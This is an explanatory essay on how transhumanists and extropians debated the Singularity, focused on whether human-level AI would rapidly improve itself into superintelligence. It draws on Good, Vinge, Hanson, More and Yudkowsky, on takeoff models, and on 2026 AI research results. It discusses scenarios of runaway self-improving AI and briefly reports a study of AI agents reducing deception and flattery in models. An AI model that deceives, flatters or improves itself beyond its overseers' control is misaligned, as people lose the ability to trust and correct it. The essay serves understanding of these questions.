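# Transhumanist and Extropian Critiques of the Singularity

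## What did transhumanists and extropians mean by the Singularity?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The movement took its modern form in California in the late 1980s and grew through a magazine, mailing lists and small volunteer organisations. Many members came to expect a technological Singularity, a break in history caused by greater-than-human intelligence, quite possibly within their lifetimes. Others disputed this expectation or the way its advocates held it. These critics include the philosopher Max More, who co-founded the first of the movement's organisations; the economist Robin Hanson; the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg; the sociologist James Hughes; and the British futurist David Wood. They all take seriously the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, but they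 dispute how suddenly such machines would change the world, whether anyone can predict when this would happen, and how believing in the Singularity affects a movement.

People who said they did or did not believe in the Singularity often meant different events by the word, which explains part of their disagreement.

### Good's argument and Vinge's dates

The central idea is older than the movement and comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent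 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He expected it to run on vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought human survival depended on building it early. His argument does not specify how long each round of redesign would take, and much of the later dispute is about this.

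Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularised the name and attached dates to it. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

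Vinge expected the change to be fast because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world itself, over generations, while humans can simulate them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and that the change might come "in the blink of an eye". The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress that keeps accelerating. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was the superhuman mind. He considered a human-like mind that merely ran faster to be only a weak form of this, since a dog's mind run at very high speed would probably not reach human insight even after a thousand years.

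The 1993 essay combines a new kind of mind, very rapid change, and a future that present-day models cannot describe. Good's argument includes the first two. Vinge also acknowledged that the Singularity might never happen. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers thought, hardware progress could level off before a new kind of mind emerged.

### The groups

Max More and a collaborator who wrote as Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in these circles, writes in *A history of transhumanist thought* that the institute's conferences mattered less than its mailing list, where many people first met transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s. Extropians were the transhumanists who gathered around the institute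 and the list. Their early principles included "boundless expansion" and "spontaneous order", a libertarian idea that More later replaced with "open society". The list's regulars included Hanson, Sandberg, the programmer Hal Finney and the futurist Alexander Chislenko, though Bostrom notes that some regulars liked the discussion but weren't joiners.

Bostrom and the British utilitarian thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 to give transhumanists of all political views a common organisation. In *Announcement*, posted to the extropians' mailing list, Bostrom (1998) invited them to join and said the association aimed to make transhumanism "a mainstream academic discipline". Over fifty people commented on drafts of its founding FAQ, and More and Sandberg contributed ideas to it. Hughes became the association's secretary after a meeting in 2001 and turned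 a loose network into an incorporated body with local chapters. It took the name Humanity+ at the end of the decade, and control of its board was later disputed.

Hughes also gave the movement's left wing its programme. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he compared the extropians' libertarianism with the association's liberal democratic outlook and a "radical democratic" transhumanism, and argued that a democratic version was more likely to win a mass following. Its adherents, left-of-centre transhumanists who want public regulation of new technology and equal access to it, came to call themselves technoprogressives. Their main base has been the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Hughes and Bostrom set up in 2004.

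The Singularitarians formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on artificial intelligence who argued at length on the extropians list. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The word "Singularitarian" had meant anyone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed it to people who think creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work towards it, and he called "act" the key word.

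Yudkowsky offered a number of principles for Singularitarians but treated only four as part of the definition. The first, Singularity, concerns what a person thinks the event will be. Yudkowsky observed that this belief shapes people strongly, although it ought to make little practical difference. In his view, someone who expects an economic boom that ends poverty should put in about the same effort as someone who expects the planet's mass to become computers. Under Activism, a Singularitarian looks for or creates opportunities to bring the event about. Under Ultratechnology, the Singularity is a natural event triggered by technology. Yudkowsky accepted people with religious motives but asked them to keep their religion out of the engineering and the terminology, because he feared that others would hijack such a powerful idea. Globalism requires a willingness to share the fate of everybody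 else. A person who hopes to be the first to transfer his mind to a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind may be working for a Singularity, but Yudkowsky would not call him a Singularitarian.

The remaining principles describe what most Singularitarians think, but someone can reject them and still be a Singularitarian. One is Apotheosis, the hope of endless growth for every human being, which Yudkowsky conceded might be unattainable.

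By this definition, a person could think the Singularity was certain and still not be a Singularitarian if they did nothing about it. Yudkowsky also accepted as Singularitarians people who understood the Singularity as drastic change from accelerating technology, so a critic of sudden transformation could in principle qualify.

### Hanson's discussion of 1998

Two years before Yudkowsky's principles, Hanson, a sceptic, ran the largest collective attempt to examine the idea. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the topic had filled thousands of conversations, which wandered so widely that they rarely examined any one point. He therefore limited the discussion to Vinge's writings and asked 34 people for comments. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) set a limit of 1,500 words. The invitees included Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the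 AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the economist Hal Varian.

None of those five wrote anything. The thirteen who did came mostly from transhumanist circles, and included More, Sandberg, Bostrom, Chislenko, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. The science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick and the physicist Michael Nielsen also contributed. Their contributions are a good record of what insiders thought, but they are a poor guide to what AI researchers thought at the time.

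Vinge answered each comment, and from 6 to 19 September the debate moved to the extropians list, where anyone could join in. Hanson arranged for Vinge and the commentators to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line. In *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) told readers that he would be both editor and participant and would try to make clear which role he was in. He asked them to keep to a few central issues, to state a claim before debating it, and to offer evidence and analysis instead of declarations of belief.

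They complied only in part. Within a week Hanson complained that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, and that participants preferred their own concept of the Singularity to Vinge's. Yudkowsky (1998) quoted the complaint in his answer but did not see the problem. Hanson explained that he had picked Vinge's version to avoid a concept "that becomes all things to all people". In a further exchange on the list, Yudkowsky replied that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it, and that he himself was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity". Both had a point, since nobody can refute a claim that changes with each speaker, but a flaw in Vinge's wording would not show that superhuman minds are impossible or far off.

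In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) described three possible futures: no Singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; a hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt passage to superhuman intelligence; and a soft takeoff, meaning a gradual one. He thought a very hard takeoff was most likely. He ranked no Singularity second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large systems.

The online edition of *Extropy* published the comments, Vinge's replies and a selection of the list messages that November. In *ANNOUNCE*, Chislenko (1998) called the Singularity "a very interesting extropian concept, and also highly controversial". Fifteen years later, *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology that More co-edited, republished contributions by eight of the commentators as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

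### One word, several claims

The Extropianism FAQ, the extropians' own reference document, defines the Singularity as the time when progress is fastest. In the answers that Hibbert, Eder and colleagues wrote for it, technology supports a larger population, which puts more brains to work, so progress accelerates until it nears physical limits such as the speed of light. The Singularity is singular only in the sense that it happens once, and the definition does not involve a superhuman mind. The FAQ distinguishes this from Vinge's Singularity, which it describes as a horizon past which nobody can say anything useful and which should recede as people approach it.

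Bostrom's comment of 1998 supplied the most useful tool for sorting this out. He separated three claims:

- **Superintelligence:** somebody will create intelligence greater than human.
- **Verticality:** at some point technological development will become extremely fast, so that its curve turns nearly vertical.
- **Unpredictability:** beyond some point people can foresee almost nothing.

Bostrom noted that Vinge seemed to hold all three claims, but that it was unclear whether all three belonged to the definition. For example, it was unclear whether there would have been a Singularity if superintelligence arrived suddenly but the world afterwards proved fairly predictable. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, though one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other. Vinge replied that he regarded Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

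Sandberg drew different distinctions, which Broderick passed on in his comment. In the Transcension, people become something more than human and unknowable, through augmentation or uploading (transferring a mind to a computer). The Inflexion Point is when an S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and begins to flatten, much as in the FAQ. The Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is the date after which events become too strange to forecast. Such a horizon can result from the observer's ignorance alone, without the change in the world that the Transcension involves.

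More gave his own classification of three types of Singularity in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an interview with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity. The first was the prediction horizon. He noted that some people tie it to a fixed date, while others let it move forward with the observer. In the second, which he named after Moravec, human-level AI leads immediately to superintelligent AI. The superintelligent AI outpaces humans, with no guarantee of a place for them, although in more optimistic versions it raises them to its own level. The third was More's own Surge, a historically brief but continuous transition to a posthuman condition. People could be at different stages of it at the same time, and very long lives might come before superintelligence.

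Later readers are most likely to meet the classification Yudkowsky wrote for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He described three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, Kurzweil's, is that technological change feeds on itself, and its strong claim is that this change follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. The core claim of the Event Horizon school, Vinge's, is that minds better than human will make the future different in kind, and its strong claim is that nobody less intelligent can predict what those minds will do. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, Good's and Yudkowsky's own, is that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, and its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process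 runs away like a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, means predicting what the Event Horizon school considers unpredictable. The forecast also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after minds much faster than human ones take it over, which the Intelligence Explosion school denies. Yudkowsky dismissed the FAQ's inflexion point because nothing followed from that definition.

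Bostrom's three claims make it possible to compare these meanings directly.

| Meaning | Who described it | Superintelligence | Verticality | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Singularity of 1993 | Vinge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inflexion Point | Hibbert and colleagues; Sandberg | Not needed | A peak, then slower progress | No |
| Transcension | Sandberg | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Prediction Horizon | Sandberg; More | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
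| AI-Singularity | More | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Surge | More | Yes | No: fast but continuous | In large part |
| Accelerating Change | Yudkowsky | Not needed | Steep but smooth | No |
| Event Horizon | Yudkowsky | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Intelligence Explosion | Good; Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Not needed |

The term kept gaining meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature, among them a crisis caused by growing complexity and a rate of progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which few people if any thought plausible. He found three main groupings: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He also asked, across all of them, whether the takeoff happens in one small group or across the whole economy, and whether it runs on the timescale of computers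 or of human history. Academic usage has since become more abstract. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adopts a scheme in which a singularity hypothesis is the claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

A critic can therefore reject one column of the table and accept another. Bostrom took superintelligence very seriously but thought it unfortunate that some people had included Unpredictability in the definition. Chislenko, who announced the 1998 discussion to the list, wrote in his comment that he no longer expected any single point at which development would speed up without limit or break.

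More is the most striking case, because he had co-founded the institute on whose mailing list much of this took place. In 1998 he had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that it would quickly become superintelligence, or that superintelligence would transform the world overnight. He forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity". When Kurzweil asked him in 2002 whether he expected a Singularity, More said he expected one "of the third kind", by which he meant the Surge. Kurzweil replied that his own laws of technological evolution implied at least that much within the first half of the century. In under four years More had gone from sceptic to believer, though his forecast had hardly changed.

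## Would human-level AI quickly make itself far smarter?

Most people who heard Vinge present the Singularity could not believe that anyone would build a machine as intelligent as a person. If they granted that, they rarely objected to the next step, from human-level AI to superintelligence. Max More accepted the first step but objected to the second. In a 1998 comment, he disputed the assumption that superintelligence "will follow quickly and almost automatically".

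Max More conceded that once a machine can think as well as a person, its owners can quickly improve it by running it faster. But a very fast human-like mind would still have to do experiments, wait for the results, and get help from slower minds. It would also have a person's limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. More thought a few such minds would hardly change anything, while millions working together would bring impressively swift improvement without a break in history.

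Max More's main argument was that human-level intelligence already exists in humans, and cognitive scientists have not used it to raise themselves or anybody else to a higher level. He saw no reason why machines of the same ability should do better. A single AI might think much faster than a single scientist, but a community of scientists can get through just as much thinking by dividing up a problem. The scientists lack fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, which speed alone does not supply. More accepted that a superintelligence, once it existed, would find it easier to build something smarter still. He questioned only the first jump, which he thought might take years, decades or even centuries.

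Chislenko similarly argued that better hardware alone would not produce greater intelligence. If programmers can model the intelligence of a small insect today, he wrote, then having a million times the memory and speed in forty years will give them only "a lot of very fast insects". Going further requires better design methods, which must come either from slow humans or from automated evolution, in which a program breeds and tests many variants. Chislenko thought automated evolution had great promise, but he expected it to be held back by slow test cycles in fields such as spacecraft control, and by safety requirements in fields such as nuclear power and heart transplants.

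Vinge answered More by describing a future in which nobody ever reaches human-level AI, a more pessimistic scenario than More's own. He called the obstacle "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. Under the Counterpoint, the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in hardware adds the same fixed amount. Vinge did not assert that this was true, but he said he would bet on it if programmers went on engineering large systems deterministically. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought the Singularity was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. The leading AI systems are now neural networks, which developers train on data instead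 of programming rule by rule, so the shift Vinge described has happened, roughly on his schedule.

### Easy improvements come first

Hanson's objection was more general than More's because it applies to a mind at any level. He argued that a sensible engineer redesigning itself to be smarter would make the easiest improvements first, so the task would get harder as the engineer got better at it. He thought some people were instead imagining an engineer that makes itself 1% smarter, then does the same again a little faster. That engineer's intelligence would reach infinity within a finite time if the task stayed equally hard each time.

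He gave four examples. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the gain from further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly, along a power law. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach, but they rose at a steady rate. Computers made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks got harder at the same time.

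A made-up example shows how much the outcome depends on how quickly improvements get harder. Suppose that each improvement raises a machine's intelligence by 1%, that the first takes one month, and that the machine's working speed rises in proportion to its intelligence. If every improvement is equally hard, the second takes 1/1.01 months, the third takes 1/1.01² months, and so on. These times add up to 1/(1 − 1/1.01) = 101 months, so infinitely many improvements fit into about eight and a half years. If each improvement is 1% harder than the one before, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, so every step takes a month and intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement is 2% harder, the steps take longer and longer, and intelligence grows along a nearly straight line.

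| Each 1% improvement is | First doubling takes about | Second doubling takes about | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As hard as the last | 50 months | 25 months | Infinite after 101 months |
| 1% harder than the last | 70 months | 70 months | Exponential |
| 2% harder than the last | 100 months | 200 months | Roughly linear |

One percentage point of difficulty per step separates the rows. The general form is

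dI/dt = c·I^r

where I is intelligence, t is time, c sets the initial pace, and r says how strongly present intelligence speeds up further growth. The three rows correspond to r = 2, r = 1 and r = 0. Whenever r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. No real quantity does that, so the result means only that growth runs away until something outside the equation stops it. At r = 1 the doubling time stays constant. Below 1 each doubling takes longer than the last, although for r between 0 and 1 the machine still gains more each month than it did the month before. If r is negative, even the monthly gains shrink.

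The exponent r determines the shape of the curve, but not how long the growth takes. In the first row, the machine needs about 91 months to become ten times as intelligent, and all further growth happens in the remaining ten months. A person could therefore accept Good's intelligence explosion and still agree with More that human-level AI would take years to become far smarter.

### Yudkowsky's reply to More

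Yudkowsky (1998) wrote the longest answer. In *Singularity Analysis*, he called More's point "the best objection raised" because it concerned how minds work and so had an answer. He based his reply on a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite itself. He had described this program at length in another document, but nobody had built one.

Yudkowsky argued that a human-level AI would be more capable than a human because it would combine human understanding with a computer's speed and accuracy at simple operations. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to Deep Blue, the program that beat him. Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to some square and have a million moves examined in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky added that an AI could have a "codic cortex", a kind of sense organ for program code. People use the visual cortex to rotate objects in their heads,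 but they have no similar aid for writing software, and he compared programming to learning geometry without a visual cortex. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive code directly and program much better than its makers.

This partly answers More's argument about cognitive scientists. They have human-level intelligence but cannot read or edit their own brains, whereas a program can at least copy its own code and test changes to it. Yudkowsky also answered the claim that a community can match a fast individual, suggesting that six billion people who know a trillion words between them may still be worse off than an AI that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the concept of a letter.

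Yudkowsky then described self-improvement in terms of three quantities. Power is the AI's computing capacity, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from each unit of power, and intelligence lets it improve its own code and so raise its efficiency. Power is fixed in the short term, so further progress depends on intelligence and efficiency raising each other. If each gain in intelligence yields only a tiny gain in efficiency, the AI gets stuck at a bottleneck. If the efficiency gains are large enough to sustain the process, the AI has passed what he called the Transcend Point. He guessed that this happens when the AI understands its own architecture, because it can then design new abilities as well as speed up existing ones.

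This scheme does not rule out a bottleneck at the human level, and Yudkowsky said repeatedly that More could be right. He even strengthened More's case by pointing out that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mark a barrier that any mind runs into. "The same place as all the other sentients" would then be a reasonable guess for where AIs will stop. But he answered that genes, rather than human intelligence, wire human brains, and they do so through a much simpler process. Any bottleneck at the human level would therefore lie in that process and would imply little about a mind that redesigns itself.

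In the end Yudkowsky expected a bottleneck below the human level, then a sharp jump that would carry the AI rapidly past the human level. He thought an AI with exactly the wrong balance of power and efficiency might stay at the human level for years, ten at most. He and More thus disagreed less than their tone suggests, because More's range began at "years", which Yudkowsky allowed as an unlikely exception.

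### The exchange with Hanson

Yudkowsky posted this analysis to the extropians list, and on 8 September Hanson asked what its conclusions were based on, if not on other processes by which intelligence has grown. People today know and can do vastly more than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago. Hanson argued that in that history, people took the big, easy gains early, whole societies improved together rather than any single creature improving itself alone, and most growth came from accumulating small improvements. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a very long run of big, easy gains.

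Yudkowsky replied that analogies were inappropriate because nature contains no intelligence that enhances itself. Evolution improves humans from outside, but an AI that rewrites itself is also the thing being improved, and he expected this to produce sudden jumps separated by long halts. Hanson disagreed that self-improvement was new. He argued that a culture can change itself by choosing what its adults teach the young, which makes cultures "as 'self-enhancing' as you like". He agreed that human history contained breakthroughs, but said they had raised the rate of growth without causing sudden leaps in its level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years. He concluded that history gave some reason to expect faster growth in future, but little reason to expect "AI gods in a few weeks".

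They also disagreed about the history of AI. Yudkowsky saw a handful of great insights among many failures. His example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that applied its rules of thumb to improving those same rules. Hanson argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, someone could write them on one page, and anybody who read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which he considered plainly false. He added that Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that most of the big wins were in the past, and had gone on to CYC, a project to enter common-sense knowledge piece by piece.

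Yudkowsky answered that one can state the central idea of general relativity in two sentences and still need years to understand it. He said that Lenat was simply wrong and that CYC had failed all its major goals. Later developments favour Yudkowsky on CYC, since today's systems learned most of what they know from text rather than from entries made by hand. There is less support for the seed AI, because the systems that now write software came out of ever larger training runs by large companies and many small engineering improvements, which looks more like the history Hanson described.

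On 17 September Hanson pressed Yudkowsky to say which growth processes he would accept as relevant, listing candidates such as the evolution of the biosphere, economic growth, human and animal learning, the growth of cities, scientific progress and advances in computer hardware. Yudkowsky replied, "None, of course," and said the valid reasons for his hypothesis were accessible only through technical knowledge. This was the weakest point in his case, because he had ruled out all comparisons and the machine he was describing did not exist, so nobody else could test his projection.

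The debate became more exact at the end of the month. Yudkowsky had written the AI's progress as a series in which a function C gives the size of the next gain at each level of intelligence. As Yudkowsky quotes him, Hanson pointed out that calling this process "feedback" doesn't settle how fast intelligence grows. If C is concave, so that extra intelligence adds less and less to the next gain, growth is slower than exponential. If C is convex, growth is faster than exponential, though it may still be very slow for a long time. These cases correspond to r below 1 and r above 1. Hanson asked why the convex case was more realistic.

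Yudkowsky answered that steady progress would be a remarkable coincidence. He argued that an AI cannot use the same trick twice, so a small gain leads to nothing further, while a big gain lets it redesign itself and make another big gain. It would therefore either improve rapidly or stall. Hanson offered a more concrete picture, in which the AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or brings a gain of 10%. As the AI improves, it evaluates and implements ideas faster. But it starts with the most promising ones, so later it has to examine more ideas to find one that works, and each takes more effort to implement. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the difficulty of the problems.

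Yudkowsky welcomed this as "the kind of argument I wanted to hear" and accepted it for an AI at any one level of intelligence, but he was concerned with the succession of levels. He compared the AI to a climber on a ladder where each rung gives the climber a longer reach. If the climber can reach the next rung from every rung, it goes all the way up, but if it fails at one after a few tries, it stays there until a human helps. Human societies advance steadily because they contain people of many abilities, and somebody always gets past the obstacle eventually. An AI has a single level of intelligence, he argued, although he admitted that this need not be strictly true.

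Hanson said that the same objection applied one level up, since people also try the best ideas for new architectures first. Yudkowsky replied that each jump in intelligence lets the AI draw up a new list of ideas. On 28 September, Hanson granted this but wrote that the same thing happens in many other growth processes, which always had the potential to grow faster than exponentially but rarely did. He asked whether there were any arguments that AI should be different.

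Neither man had measured r, so the exchange could only repeat itself, as Hanson complained. He had shown that self-improvement does not by itself imply an explosion, but his examples could not rule one out, because the improved product never took over all the work of improvement. Computers, for example, helped human engineers design chips but did not replace them.

### Stross and Naam

In June 2011, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross wrote that he could not prove a hard takeoff was impossible, but that he expected neither a hard takeoff nor a slow one. *Stross on Singularity*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes him as saying that readers of his novel *Accelerando* sometimes took him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes what he expected instead: "increasingly solicitous machines defining our environment", which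 sense what people need and respond to it.

Stross based his argument on motives. He argued that people will build machines that attend to their users, and that such a machine will treat its users' needs as its own, with no inner self to compete with them. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, reposted on CodeProject, he wrote that it would be no more likely to bootstrap itself to a higher intelligence with different motives than a person's right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride off. He may be right about the machine's motives, but it could work on improving itself without wanting to if the company that owns it assigned the task, as AI companies now do.

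Ramez Naam's argument was closer to Hanson's. Naam did not expect a Singularity soon, although he remarks, in a passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014), that people assumed he did because he wrote novels about brain implants and uploading and taught at Singularity University. According to Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, he was entirely convinced that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, but thought they were "tremendously harder and further away" than the keenest advocates believed.

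Naam drew his evidence from computational chemistry, in a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, but modelling molecules is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest and crudest methods, it grows as the square of the size (N²). If the difficulty of designing a mind grows the same way, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself, which Naam wrote is "not escape velocity".

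His arithmetic needs a correction. The 70% seems to come from the square root of 2, about 1.41, which is some 70% of 2. This treats the new design as 1.41 times as intelligent as the human team, which would be right only if the team could build no more than its own equal. In Naam's example, the team has just built a mind twice as intelligent as itself. If the AI has the same time as the team had, and the square law holds for both, its doubled ability gives a design 1.41 times as intelligent as the AI, or 2.83 times as intelligent as the team. The next design is 3.36 times as intelligent as the team, and later ones approach 4. So a weaker form of Naam's conclusion holds as long as every project starts from scratch and takes equally long. If each AI can build on the work of the one before, the square law gives linear growth, as in the last row of the table.

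The novelist William Hertling wrote a rebuttal within weeks, *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). He argued that the answer is unknown, rather than that Naam was wrong, and compared the question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, whose factors nobody knows well enough to calculate a result. In Naam's case the unknown factor is the exponent. Nothing about chemistry shows that the difficulty of designing minds grows as the square of their intelligence, and an exponent a little below 1 would turn linear growth into an explosion.

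### Measuring diminishing returns

Economists have since measured how fast ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad uses their results in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easiest fish first and the remaining ones are harder to catch. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. In the case closest to AI, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because the industry put in vastly more people and money.

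That last figure weakens the claim that steady progress would be a coincidence. Chip capacity grew steadily for forty years because companies kept increasing their effort enough to offset the growing difficulty.

Thorstad also asks how much growth an intelligence explosion needs. Even a machine whose intelligence doubled every two years would take twenty years to become a thousand times as intelligent, so most advocates assume growth faster than exponential. In Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Such growth would also have to continue over many orders of magnitude. World population, for example, grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 paper projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Thorstad concludes that advocates bear the burden of proof and have not met it.

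He is right that the advocates need to argue for sustained growth, but his own figure for chips supports the sceptics less than it appears to. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three-million-fold, while the research needed for each doubling rose only eighteenfold. If chip designers had become faster in proportion to their chips, each doubling would have come sooner than the last, and r would have been well above 1. Growth can therefore still explode when ideas get harder to find, provided that researchers' ability rises faster than the difficulty.

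The designers did not become three million times faster, which was Hanson's point about engineers and Moore's law. A faster chip does not make a researcher better by the same factor. If software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, as under Vinge's Counterpoint, then a three-million-fold increase in hardware yields only a few modest software gains, and the difficulty of further progress soon outweighs them. Thorstad raises a related problem when he asks in what sense of "intelligence" machines could have become thirty-three million times more intelligent in fifty years. The value of r depends on what people measure, and for self-improvement the relevant measure is the ability to do AI research.

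Recent work on the question has therefore turned to software. *The AI explosion might never happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes an analysis of a feedback loop in which better software lets the same computers do more research, which improves the software again. If the returns to that research, r, are above 1, each doubling in software comes faster than the last, even with no new hardware; if r is below 1, each comes more slowly, in a "software fizzle". According to the analysis, returns would in practice worsen before software reached infinity, so r could start above 1 but would eventually fall below it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts three outcomes as recursive self-improvement: an explosion, a rise in the speed of progress by some multiple, and gains that quickly fizzle out. The second outcome is close to More's Surge.

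### AI research in 2025 and 2026

The self-improvement loop that the extropians discussed in 1998 now exists in part. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, though people still choose the goals and run the projects. This gives some evidence about the premises of that discussion.

More saw no reason why machines should do better than human scientists at the science of intelligence, but they have done so in one narrow part of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten faults, such as deception and a tendency to flatter the user, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could measure these faults,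 so they could see at once whether an idea had helped.

Research without such a measure has gone worse. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. In 1998, Hanson pictured an AI with a list of ideas that it must evaluate and implement. The agents of 2026 are very good at implementing ideas, and they can evaluate them by testing when a test takes few resources. They are poor at telling in advance which ideas deserve a test that takes many resources, and the search through the list gets longer as the easy ideas run out.

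Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against More. He thought that humans could match a fast machine by dividing the work among themselves, and that faster thinking would achieve little without new ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, when mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. That month an AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about the limits of efficient computation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. Whole communities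 had divided up these problems for decades without solving them, and the models solved them with new ideas as well as speed.

The implications of these proofs for self-improvement are less clear. A program that does mathematics needs no laboratory, and the proof-checking language Lean can check a formal proof automatically. The local smoothing proof was translated into Lean the day after the models found it. But testing a new idea for training a large model requires training one, which takes expensive hardware and often weeks. More's remark that fast minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results therefore holds for AI research, though it has little force in pure mathematics.

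The record also fits badly with Yudkowsky's single scale of intelligence. Models that prove conjectures beyond any human mathematician do no better than chance at ranking research proposals. AI has passed the human level in one skill after another over several years, rather than reaching it on a single day and then either shooting past it or getting stuck. This is much as More expected when he wrote that superintelligence might come in small steps. Yudkowsky did say that slow improvement could happen if humans intervened or added computing power, and both have happened on a vast scale, so the gradual approach to human ability does not refute him, although he expected the sharp jump to begin below that level.

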